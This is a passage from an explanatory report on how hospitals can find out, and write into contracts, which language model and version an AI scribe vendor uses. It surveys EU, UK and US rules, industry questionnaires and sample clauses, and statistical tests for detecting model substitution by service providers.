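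Article 53 covers what the model developer must disclose to the application vendor. The vendor already knew the model's name, but now it also has a right to a description of the model. Article 53 doesn't require the vendor to give a hospital either the name or the description.

The Act makes an exception for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to be classed as posing "systemic risk". A vendor that builds on a smaller open model may have to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to publish.

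The Act also covers vendors that train a model further. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few scribe vendors would reach that threshold by training on visit notes. Those that did would take on a model developer's duties, but these are owed to regulators, the public and other companies building products, and a hospital that only uses the finished scribe isn't such a company.

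The second link, from vendor to hospital, has its own rules, but the detailed ones apply only to products the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may well not be classed as high-risk.

For a high-risk product, Article 13 requires the vendor, which the law calls the "provider", to give the hospital instructions that identify the vendor and describe the product's purpose, accuracy, limitations and any changes planned in advance. The vendor must also keep a separate technical file describing any pre-trained systems it took from other companies, such as a base model, and how it used or modified them. That description would answer much of Alder Valley's question, but the vendor prepares the file for regulators and the bodies that assess the product, and the hospital has no general right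 to read it.

The duties on model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some products and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Those dates matter little to hospitals with an ordinary AI scribe, since the rules probably wouldn't give them the model's name.

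### Scribes in the NHS

NHS England published guidance specifically for scribes in April 2025. It distinguishes products that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise the visit. A product that summarises is likely to count as a medical device, which has to be registered with the British device regulator. Hospitals are also expected to check data protection, security and clinical safety before deploying a scribe.

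The clinical safety standards are the rules most likely to reveal which model a product uses. A supplier has to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which explains why the product is acceptably safe, and the hospital does the same for its own use of the product. These documents have to be revised when the product changes significantly, and a supplier's safety officer would have trouble arguing that replacing the language model was not a significant change. But the standards predate products like these and cover hazards, so the supplier can largely decide how precisely a safety case identifies the model.

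NHS England also set up a registry of scribe suppliers that declare they meet the national requirements, which saves each hospital from collecting the same certificates. Suppliers certify themselves, so an entry isn't evidence that an inspector has confirmed the declaration. The registry lists suppliers and isn't designed to track their models, which can change several times under the same supplier name.

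### State laws

American states have passed several AI laws that affect hospitals, and most of the ones about healthcare protect patients. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Alder Valley could comply with laws like these without knowing whose model it uses, because it only has to tell patients that AI was involved.

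Other laws make companies publish information about models. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI, including companies that substantially modify someone else's system, to post a summary of their training data. A vendor that trained its own version of a model might have to describe the visit notes it used, but the law's list of required items covers datasets and doesn't include the base model. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A hospital could learn a lot about Claude from documents like these without learning whether its AI scribe uses Claude.

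Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the state law closest in structure to what a hospital needs. As passed, it requires the developer of a high-risk system to tell deployers, such as hospitals, about the training data, known limitations, and how the developer tested the system for discrimination. But the required information doesn't include the base model's name, and the law is aimed at systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as whether somebody gets care, which a note-drafting tool doesn't obviously do.

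### Federal purchasing

Federal agencies get better terms than private hospitals because the government can set conditions on what it buys. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-22, a memo on buying AI that directs agencies to use contract terms requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features or components to a product. This covers AI added in an update, though a vendor might argue that a newer version of the same model isn't a new component.

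A second memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It mainly enforces a presidential order against ideological bias in language models, but it also tells agencies what documentation to obtain when they buy one. The minimum includes an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. For some purchases, agencies may ask for more, including information about changes that a company other than the original developer has made to the model.

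A model card normally names the model, so this comes closest of these American rules to giving Alder Valley the answer it wants. But a vendor might instead supply a system card for its own product, and a card describes a model at release, not the snapshot that answered a particular request. The memo also fits buying a chatbot better than buying a scribe with a language model inside it.

Both memos bind federal agencies, including the VA and its hospitals, so Alder Valley can't invoke them. It may still benefit if its vendor also sells to the VA, because the vendor will already have had to collect the documents and a private hospital can ask for them in its contract.

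### The rules compared

| Rule | Who learns what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes (US) | Selected hospital staff can read 31 facts about predictive tools supplied with a certified record system. None is the base model's name or version. | In force until December 28, when HTI-5 removes them |
| Section 1557 nondiscrimination rule (US) | The hospital must try to find out which tools use traits such as race or sex. The vendor has no matching duty to answer. | In force |
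| FDA device rules (US) | The FDA gets the application and the component list. The hospital gets the labelling, which need not name a base model. Most note-drafting scribes are outside the rules. | In force; much of the AI advice is guidance, not law |
| Master file for foundation models (US) | The FDA would get confidential details from the model developer. The device maker and the hospital might get none. | Proposal |
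| HIPAA (US) | The vendor knows its subcontractors, and HHS can inspect its records. The hospital has no general right to a list. | In force |
| GDPR, Article 28 (EU and UK) | The hospital learns which companies process its data and hears about new ones in advance. It learns the developer's name only if the developer receives data, and never the version. | In force |
| EU AI Act, model developers | The vendor gets documentation on the model. The hospital gets nothing directly. | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
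| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Regulators can see which outside models the vendor used. The hospital gets instructions that need not name them. | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules to 2027 and 2028 |
| NHS England guidance and registry | The hospital gets a safety case, which may identify the model. The registry shows which suppliers say they comply. | In use; suppliers certify themselves |
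| California and Texas AI laws | Patients learn that AI was used. The public gets information about training data and new frontier models, but not about which products use them. | In force |
| OMB memos M-25-22 and M-26-04 (US) | Federal buyers should get notice of new AI components and a model, system or data card. Private hospitals get nothing directly. | In force for federal agencies |

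## What buyers can ask for in questionnaires and contracts

No general law makes Alder Valley's vendor name its model, so the hospital has to ask for the name and then have it written into the contract. In *Health Sector AI Commitments* (2023), some American healthcare organisations voluntarily pledged "comprehensive tracking of applications powered by frontier models" (the most advanced foundation models). A hospital can keep that pledge only if its vendors tell it which models they use.

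Three groups have published free material that a hospital can use to ask which AI model a product is built on. With the two more detailed sets, Alder Valley would probably learn the model family, but it would need to add its own wording to learn the exact version.

### A disclosure framework and a model card

The Health AI Partnership, coordinated from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, described its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists the five domains of information the partnership thinks vendors should disclose: what the system does and for whom, how well it performs and whether it complies with regulations, how the vendor looks after data, what integration requires, and how the vendor will support and monitor the product after launch.

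None of the five domains is specifically about the model's identity. A question about the base model would fit in the first and a question about notice of changes in the last, but a vendor could answer at length under either heading without naming a model. The partnership expects hospitals to customise the framework. A hospital that adopts it should check that its customised copy includes questions about the base model, its exact version and advance notice of changes, and add any that are missing.

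Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, argues that a model card suits clinicians but doesn't give purchasing staff enough detail. He also runs Vega Health, which is building a marketplace for AI products, so he benefits if hospitals become more demanding. He is right that a summary can't support a purchase on its own, but one model card has a line for the base model.

That card comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working group for it included people from hospitals, Microsoft, Amazon and several AI vendors. CHAI (2024) included an entry in its draft documentation called "Foundation models used in application, if applicable" and told vendors to give version information, which was more than federal law required. CHAI designed the card partly to help companies comply with HTI-1, the rule whose AI requirements end this month, and many entries carry the number of the HTI-1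 paragraph they satisfy. The foundation model entry has no such number, so the end of those requirements doesn't change the reasons for filling it in.

CHAI's examples of a good answer are "ChatGPT 4, Claude 3, or others". ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models, and Claude 3 was a family of three models at different prices. A vendor that followed these examples would give the hospital only a family name.

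The card has a separate "version" entry for the release of the product or its model, and another for outside companies whose technology is part of the product. Vendors also describe how and how often they make updates. "Quarterly, after internal testing" would be an acceptable answer, even though it wouldn't commit the vendor to telling anyone before a change. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* still called the card a draft two years after the first draft.

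### The council's 94 questions

The most detailed material is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is an industry body that advises the US government on threats to healthcare, and its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. In its announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the council says the guide responds to gaps in what vendors disclose.

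Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health, a health system, co-led the work with Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations. The guide recommends inventories, vendor scorecards and regular reassessments, which are the kind of work such software handles. Censinet's commercial interest is worth remembering when the guide recommends more assessments, but it doesn't make the advice wrong, and a hospital could follow much of it with a spreadsheet.

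The guide has 94 questions for vendors, 25 general and 69 about AI. Several would help Alder Valley. The vendor has to identify all the third-party AI services it uses and all the third-party AI components its product depends on. It also has to say whether it gives customers an inventory of AI components, how it tracks and communicates model versions, how customers hear about and approve version changes, and what happens if an outside AI service fails.

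A vendor could answer the first two questions with "Claude, through Amazon Bedrock". That gives the hospital the developer, model family and cloud platform, which is enough for most of a privacy review. But the question about versions is only about how the vendor communicates them, so the vendor can answer it completely with "in our release notes", without naming a version.

Alder Valley could fix this with one extra question: "For each feature, what exact model ID does your software send, and can the model behind that ID change?" A salesperson probably can't answer this from memory and will have to ask an engineer, who can look it up in a few minutes.

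### What the council's contract terms would do

A vendor can answer a questionnaire truthfully and later change the model. To deal with this, the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists terms to negotiate and provides 17 sample clauses that a hospital can adapt.

The list covers the model's identity better than the sample clauses do. It includes disclosure of third-party models, an inventory of outside AI services, notice when the vendor's relationships with those suppliers change, and the hospital's right to approve or reject particular subcontractors. None of the 17 sample clauses plainly requires the vendor to name its base model, so a hospital lawyer who used only the clauses could end up with a contract that doesn't identify it.

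The sample clause on updates is more useful. It requires the vendor to send release notes covering any "AI model modifications" at least 30 days before an update, and to install the update in the hospital's test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its validation criteria, so it needs to set those criteria. If an update makes the product worse, the vendor must help restore the previous version.

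This clause would cover a vendor that deliberately moves from one model to another. It's less clear whether it applies when the vendor requests a model by its alias and the developer points that alias at a newer snapshot. The vendor hasn't deployed anything, so it could argue that it had no update to announce. Google gives only two weeks' notice for one of its aliases, so a vendor relying on that notice couldn't give buyers 30 days.

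The right to reject an update also stops protecting the buyer once the old model is retired. Suppose Anthropic gives the vendor 60 days' notice that it will retire the scribe's model. The vendor takes 30 days to choose and test a replacement, then gives Alder Valley its 30 days. If the hospital rejects the replacement on the last day, it will have no scribe the next morning, because the vendor can't restore the old model.

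The council also recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product reaches the end of its life. A vendor can promise this for its scribe, but not for a rented model that the developer can retire in two months.

Another sample clause requires the hospital's written approval before the vendor changes the outside AI services that process patient data, or changes the model's architecture or training in a way that affects the data. This would cover a move from Amazon's platform to Google's but, like the European rule on processors, might well not cover a move from Opus to Haiku on the same platform. For every such change, the clause also requires a contract amendment, a new privacy assessment and approval by the hospital's governance body. If that body meets quarterly, approval could easily take longer than the developer's notice period.

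The audit clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's systems and data handling on 30 days' notice, but not those of the cloud company. The notice period also gives a careless vendor plenty of time to fix problems before the inspection.

### Whether the hospital could share what it learns

Hospitals using products built on the same model can share their findings with each other only if their contracts allow it. The council's sample confidentiality clause could hinder this because it covers "AI model architecture" and "performance benchmarks" and allows disclosure only to employees and contractors who need the information.

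The clause could keep a hospital from sharing the name of a product's base model. It applies to all of the vendor's confidential information, "including but not limited to" the listed items, and the sample wording doesn't define what counts as confidential. A vendor could mark its list of models "confidential", and a cautious hospital lawyer would then tell staff not to share it. Read literally, though, the listed items don't cover the name. A model's architecture is its internal design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, and the scribe vendor doesn't own Claude's architecture and probably doesn't know it.

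The hospital has a stronger claim to its own test results. A separate sample clause gives it ownership of the scribe's outputs and any insights derived from them. If Alder Valley's clinicians find that the scribe drops negative findings, the hospital can argue that it owns this information. The vendor could reply that the information is a performance benchmark. The council's list of terms partly supports the vendor, because it recommends keeping test results and performance metrics confidential.

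So Alder Valley could probably warn another hospital about the dropped findings, but couldn't safely name the model responsible. A hospital using a different scribe on the same model wouldn't know the warning applied to it. The clause wouldn't affect how Alder Valley used the model's name internally, for example to investigate a bad note or choose a backup vendor. The samples also protect reports to regulators about safety events.

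A one-sentence clause in the contract could let the hospital share the models' names and its own test results with other healthcare organisations. A vendor worried about competitors might accept this if the recipients also agreed to keep the information confidential. The hospital should settle the wording before it signs, because afterwards the vendor has no reason to agree.

### The AI bill of materials

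The council also tells hospitals to request an *AI bill of materials*, a structured list of the models, data and outside services that an AI product uses. The list extends the software bill of materials that makers of connected medical devices give the FDA. Because it is in a standard format, software can search it. If Alder Valley had had one from every vendor, it could have found the products affected by June's model withdrawal in minutes.

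The two main formats are SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, developed by the security organisation OWASP. Both began as ways of listing ordinary software components. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets, which can record how a model was trained and its known limitations. CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023, and can attach a model card to each one.

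CycloneDX also has entries for outside services that a product calls, which suit a rented model because it isn't a file inside the vendor's product. Both formats have a version field, but the vendor can type anything there, including an alias or just "Claude". The hospital therefore has to specify the file's contents as well as its format.

For Alder Valley's fictional scribe, the useful part of the record would fit on half a page:

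| Entry | Alder Valley's scribe, December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Feature | Drafting visit notes |
| Base model and developer | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic |
| Model ID | `claude-sonnet-5-5` (a snapshot, not an alias) |
| Cloud model platform | Amazon Bedrock, processing in the US only |
| Further training | None |
| Serving configuration | Medium reasoning effort; output limit of 1,500 tokens |
| Surrounding system | Vendor's instructions, version 41; no router |
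| Fallback model | Gemini 4 Neon, through Google's cloud |
| Speech recognition | Vendor's own model, version 7 |
| Last change | October 20, 2026: Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 |

The vendor could fill this in without any research, because its engineers chose every item on the list. The last row might be the most useful to the hospital. If Alder Valley last tested the scribe in January, it can see that its results are for an older model.

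A feature that the vendor adds later, such as one that proposes billing codes, needs a record of its own.

### A clause that names the model

A record like this goes out of date as soon as the vendor changes something, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep it current. The clause below is an example that a lawyer would need to adapt, and all its numbers are negotiable. In the clause, "Schedule A" is the record above, attached to the contract.

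1. Schedule A lists every model that may produce output for each feature, including any model that the developer may substitute. It gives each model's exact ID, cloud platform and settings, and the rule for choosing between models if there are several. The vendor will not request a model by an alias.
2. The vendor will send the hospital a revised Schedule A at least 30 days before any planned change to it. If the vendor learns that a developer or platform will retire a listed model, it will tell the hospital within two working days.
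3. If a developer, cloud company or government makes a listed model unavailable with less notice, the vendor may use only the fallback models in Schedule A. It will tell the hospital within 24 hours which model is in use and when the switch happened, and will do the same when it switches back.
4. Before a planned change, or within ten days after an emergency one, the vendor will give the hospital results for the old and new models on the same 200 test visits, with omissions counted separately. The hospital may postpone a planned change by up to 30 days, but not past the date when the old model stops working.
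5. If an unlisted model writes any notes, or the vendor misses a notice, the vendor will refund its fees for that feature for the period affected and pay for a review of a sample of the notes. After a second breach within a year, the hospital may end the contract without penalty.
6. The hospital may share Schedule A and its own test results with other healthcare organisations that agree to keep them confidential.

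The 200-visit test in paragraph 4 is a compromise, since it would still miss most changes in rare errors. The vendor also has to save the old model's output in advance, because it may be unable to run that model in an emergency.

### An emergency swap

If the government ordered the withdrawal of Sonnet 5.5, as it did with two other Anthropic models on June 12, the council's sample clause on updates would require the vendor to give Alder Valley 30 days' notice before installing a replacement. The vendor would have to break the contract or switch the scribe off for a month. The council suggests a shorter notice period of 72 hours for security patches, but replacing the model isn't a security patch, and even 72 hours' notice would leave clinicians without the scribe for three days.

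Under the illustrative clause, the vendor could switch to Gemini 4 Neon that afternoon, and Alder Valley would know by Saturday. The hospital could then warn its clinicians to read their drafts more carefully on Monday. Approving the fallback in advance also lets the vendor sign a business associate agreement with Google before it needs to switch. The council's model privacy terms call for such an agreement with every outside AI provider before that provider receives patient data.

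If Schedule A had listed Opus 5.5 as the fallback instead of Gemini, an order covering all of Anthropic's models would have removed both the main model and the fallback. A fallback on the same cloud platform as the main model wouldn't help if the platform failed. And if Alder Valley has never tested the fallback, its staff will have to rely on an unfamiliar model when they are already busy. Testing both models before the scribe goes live would be sensible, though it roughly doubles the work.

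The vendor might also call an ordinary cost-saving switch an emergency. Paragraph 3 prevents this by requiring that someone else made the model unavailable, so a price rise wouldn't qualify.

### A router

Suppose the vendor introduces a router that sends 90% of notes to Haiku 4.5 and 10% to Opus 5.5. This is a planned change, so Alder Valley gets 30 days' notice and test results. The vendor should report the results for each model separately, because an average would mostly reflect Haiku's results.

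Later, the vendor adjusts the router so that Opus writes only 2% of the notes. This is a change to Schedule A because paragraph 1 includes the rule for choosing between the two models. A clause that only listed the models would not cover it, since both are still on the list.

The vendor may well refuse to disclose that rule, calling it a trade secret. The vendor could instead agree to announce any change to the rule, without revealing the rule itself, and to report each month what share of notes each model wrote. An alert based only on the shares would be harder to get right. If it required a change of ten percentage points, it would miss the drop from 10% to 2%, even though Opus would be writing 80% fewer notes. If it were much more sensitive, a busy flu season with many simple visits could set it off.

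Paragraph 1 also covers models that a developer may substitute for the one a vendor requests. Anthropic, for example, answered some Fable 5 requests with Opus 4.8. A vendor that listed only the models it requests would have left Opus 4.8 out.

### How vendors respond

Nabla, which sells an AI scribe, has published a card in CHAI's public registry. CHAI's *Nabla Ambient AI* lists version 1.2 and a release date of January 1, 2023. The opening sections, on what the product does and who should use it, don't name a base model. The card may still name it further down, under "AI System Facts", where CHAI's template puts that information. A buyer can't infer the model from the release date, which is earlier than almost every language model a vendor would use today.

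Nabla's experience suggests that disclosure needn't be much work. Brittney Harrell, its head of information security, said much of the information for the card already existed but "just wasn't formal", according to CHAI's *Case Study* (2026). She also said vendors can be transparent without giving away intellectual property. CHAI doesn't certify the products in the registry.

Hospitals may be part of the reason vendors aren't prepared to say which model a product uses. CHAI brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate AI, and found that evaluating a single product took them between two weeks and two months, largely because they had to chase vendors for missing information. The six questions CHAI lists as common to the health systems cover validation, evidence of performance, monitoring, limitations, workflow, and what happens if performance changes. None is about which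 model the product uses, so a vendor that gets only these questions has little reason to prepare an answer about it.

Hospitals complain about unannounced changes. In July 2026, CHAI (2026) announced a guide to scribes with 42 recommended practices, and listed systems that drift "as vendors quietly update them" among the hard problems its working group repeatedly encountered. Two scribe companies, Nabla and Suki, helped lead the group, so at least some vendors acknowledge the problem.

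Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, thinks hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by how well those vendors monitor the products for them. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports her argument that nearly every product will soon contain AI that updates on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system can monitor all of it. UCLA Health has more than 1,000 IT staff, so smaller organisations can hardly expect to do the monitoring themselves.

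Nabla's *Beyond the Model Card* (2026) takes a similar view of the division of labour. It says that some health systems monitor products independently while others rely more on evidence from vendors, and that either approach is acceptable if the responsibilities are clear. The second approach would be convenient for a vendor, but a hospital that relies on the vendor's monitoring depends on the company that changed the model to report whether the change did any harm.

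### What a small clinic can negotiate

A large health system has some bargaining power over a scribe vendor, and Epic's move into the market has increased it. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) reports that Epic's AI gives hospitals an alternative to adding another vendor. Alder Valley could threaten to switch to Epic's scribe if its current vendor won't agree to a model clause. The threat is slightly awkward because Epic doesn't publicly name the models behind its scribe, and a hospital that relies on Epic for its whole record system has much less power to make Epic name them.

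Birch Lane, the small clinic, will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that small and rural organisations start with a basic set of questions, but doesn't mark which of its 94 questions are basic. For a scribe, Birch Lane could reasonably ask only three things about the model: which exact model IDs the vendor uses, which companies run them, and whether the vendor will email the clinic when either changes.

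The email is the most realistic request, because a vendor that has written a notice for one large hospital can send it to every customer at almost no cost. A right to reject updates is much more expensive, since the vendor may have to maintain and test two versions of its product. Birch Lane also has no staff to test updates. Small clinics could negotiate together through a purchasing group, or ask for the terms the vendor has already given a larger customer.

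Even the best contract depends on the vendor's honesty. If Alder Valley's vendor lists Sonnet 5.5 in Schedule A and uses Haiku 4.5 instead, it owes the hospital a refund under paragraph 5, but the hospital has to find out first. The contract does make deception riskier and gives honest vendors a reason to keep accurate records. But questionnaire answers, a model card and a bill of materials all come from the vendor, so their agreement adds no evidence unless the hospital can check them against something the vendor doesn't control.

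## What a buyer can learn by testing the product

Alder Valley's contract says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes its notes. The hospital can study the notes to check this without relying on the vendor. They might help it determine which model wrote them and whether the product has changed since the last check. Researchers have developed good tests for identifying a model, but most of them need direct access to the model, which a hospital using a finished scribe product doesn't have. Detecting a change is more practical, and a hospital with some staff time can do it well enough to be useful.

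### What it means to match a promised model

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If Alder Valley submits the same visit twice, it can get two different notes from the same model, so a test can't simply check whether two notes are identical.

For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over the texts it might return. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the auditor's problem as deciding whether the promised model's distribution, P, equals the tested service's distribution, Q, using only samples of text from each.

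A provider might replace the model for only some requests. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) write the resulting output distribution as Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the promised model's distribution, R is the substitute's, and ε is the share of requests the substitute answers. If a vendor promises Opus but sends 90% of notes to Haiku, ε is 0.9. A small ε is harder to detect because most of the samples come from the promised model.

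Any such test can flag an honest service, which is a *false alarm*, or miss a real substitution. A test's *power* is the probability that it flags a real substitution. Power depends on which model was substituted, so a test might nearly always catch another company's model but rarely catch last year's version of the advertised model. High power means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known, because a test that flagged every service would catch every substitution.

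Some sellers substitute one model for another, at least at the disreputable end of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its responses matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. The same reseller charged a premium for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its responses matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a substitute isn't always an older model. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 46% of the endpoints in that study (each one a model as served by one company) failed the identity check. These results are a poor guide to how often hospitals' suppliers substitute models, because a scribe vendor that rents Claude from Amazon is buying in a very different market.

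### Comparing samples with a reference copy

The most direct method is to get an authentic copy of the promised model and compare its output with the service's. In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Their main test works like this:

1. Choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. Collect about ten responses per prompt from the authentic copy and ten from the service.
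2. Compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and count the positions at which their text matches.
3. Check whether the service's responses resemble the authentic ones less than the responses within each group resemble each other.
4. Repeat the comparison many times with two sets of authentic responses, to learn how large a gap chance alone can produce.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that ran at lower precision or added a hidden watermark to their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 didn't match Meta's weights.

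Those results date from the summer of 2024, so they don't describe the companies today. A company may also have caused a mismatch by lowering the model's precision to save money or by making a software mistake, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the tested companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that Together saw no results before publication.

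The test also detects changes from further training. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, and the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even though the test prompts were unrelated to code. So if a scribe vendor openly trains its base model on visit notes, the resulting model could easily fail a comparison with that base model.

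*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test that also compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs. The test avoids unusual patterns of requests, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise it and use the right model only for those requests.

### Using token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, so a test can be very small. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers compared averages over repeated requests.

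In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost an estimated $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

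The method can't identify what changed, which might be the model, its precision or the company's hardware. It also requires a service that returns probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them. Alder Valley's scribe returns a finished note with no probabilities, so the hospital can't use this test.

### API-TAIL

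A service that runs the promised model can still differ from a reference copy in many small ways, such as using a higher temperature, penalising repetition or adding default instructions. A test that flags every difference will therefore raise too many false alarms. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that is meant to tolerate these differences. It relies on the fact that a change of settings tends to shift all the responses a little, while a substitute model adds some responses that are very unusual for the promised model.

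The test has three steps:

1. The auditor runs the promised model and calculates how improbable it makes each token in a response. A token's *surprisal*, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability. H is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σ² is the variance. The response's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², summed over its tokens. A score near 0 is typical.
2. The auditor adjusts the temperature used in the calculation until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
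3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are too many. To set the limit, the auditor runs the promised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For a batch of 200 responses, the limit was between five and eight.

Mei and colleagues tested two models with published weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses from 26 endpoints that they classified as honest and from endpoints serving six substitute models. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%, and 23 had rates of 0.7% or less. The researchers judged honesty from the companies' documentation and a short probe, so they couldn't entirely rule out that one of the 26 had been misclassified.

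The researchers measured the test's power by mixing a substitute's responses with genuine ones. When the substitute wrote 10% of a batch of 200 responses, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 0.99. Each setting paired a substitute with a promised model and used either short or long responses. For comparison, they adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest configurations. On short responses, neither had any power against 10% substitution by the main substitutes.

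All three of API-TAIL's weak results were for the same substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of Qwen3.8-27B. In one, with long responses from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the substitution even when the old model wrote a quarter of the responses. This matters for hospitals because a vendor that has put off an upgrade is probably more common than one that secretly uses another company's model.

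Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 endpoints was 6.9%. If a hospital ran 12 independent monthly tests at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year would be 1 − 0.931¹², or about 58%. At a rate of 0.7%, the chance would be about 8%.

An alarm can also be weak evidence when model substitution is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services substitute models, and a test detects 69% of substitutions but wrongly flags 6.9% of the other services. It would flag about 35 of the 50 and about 66 of the other 950, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.7%, about 84% would be correct. A hospital that got one alarm would have good reason to question its vendor, but not yet enough to demand a refund.

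### Random numbers and reasoning summaries

An auditor can't use API-TAIL to test for Claude, because the method needs the promised model's weights and Anthropic doesn't publish them. IRIS, a test by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this requirement by using a trusted service as the reference. The auditor asks for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at randomness, so one might produce 7 far too often, for example, and the pattern of such biases is a fingerprint. IRIS can also estimate what share of the responses came from a substitute, and it calculates in advance how many requests the test will need.

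On a set of commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that the test could distinguish well enough in its preparatory stage. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same model, because their precision and software differed. So if Alder Valley's vendor used Anthropic's own service as the reference, a genuine copy of Sonnet 5.5 on Amazon Bedrock might fail the test.

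Another method uses *reasoning summaries*, the short accounts of a model's working that some services return with the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to put a hidden mark in these summaries. The auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of the tokens it can write. A small trained add-on makes the model use tokens from its list more often, but only in summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the promised model's list and compares the count with what that model normally produces.

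This method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the type of task, with false alarms held to 1%. The mark remained detectable after sentences were shuffled and words deleted, but a more thorough rewrite reduced average detection on mathematics problems from nearly 100% to 79%. The main experiments used four small open models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model like Sonnet.

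This method also needs the provider's cooperation from the start, since the provider has to run the add-on. It checks only the summary, which could still pass if a different model wrote the answer.

### Trying these tests on Alder Valley's scribe

If Alder Valley's IT department tried to confirm that Sonnet 5.5 writes the hospital's notes, it couldn't send the model its own prompts, because the scribe takes in speech. A clinician could ask for a random number during a simulated visit, but a scribe that works properly would at most record the request. API-TAIL uses 200 requests, which cost an auditor less than 16 cents to send directly to a model. Making that many requests through the scribe, one per ten-minute visit, would take 33 hours of playing visits aloud, unless the vendor lets the hospital upload recordings.

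The department could open its own account with Anthropic and use Sonnet 5.5 as a reference. But the department wouldn't have the vendor's instructions, so its notes would differ from the scribe's even if the same model wrote both. Mei and colleagues found that hidden instructions cause this problem. One company documented that it added its own instructions to every request, and API-TAIL flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

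The vendor's software also edits the text, for example by fitting it into the hospital's template. A statistical test can't distinguish the model's wording from a heading that the software added. The reasoning summary, if there is one, never reaches the hospital.

Birch Lane would have a further problem if its vendor had trained the model on visit notes. Nobody outside the vendor would have a copy of the trained version to compare the product against, and the base model would be the wrong comparison.

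The vendor's terms may prohibit such tests. Software contracts can restrict automated use, reverse engineering or the publication of performance results. A hospital that wants to test should get written permission and a way to submit test visits in bulk while negotiating the contract.

Finally, a dishonest vendor could try to recognise the tests and treat them differently from ordinary visits. Realistic test visits make this harder.

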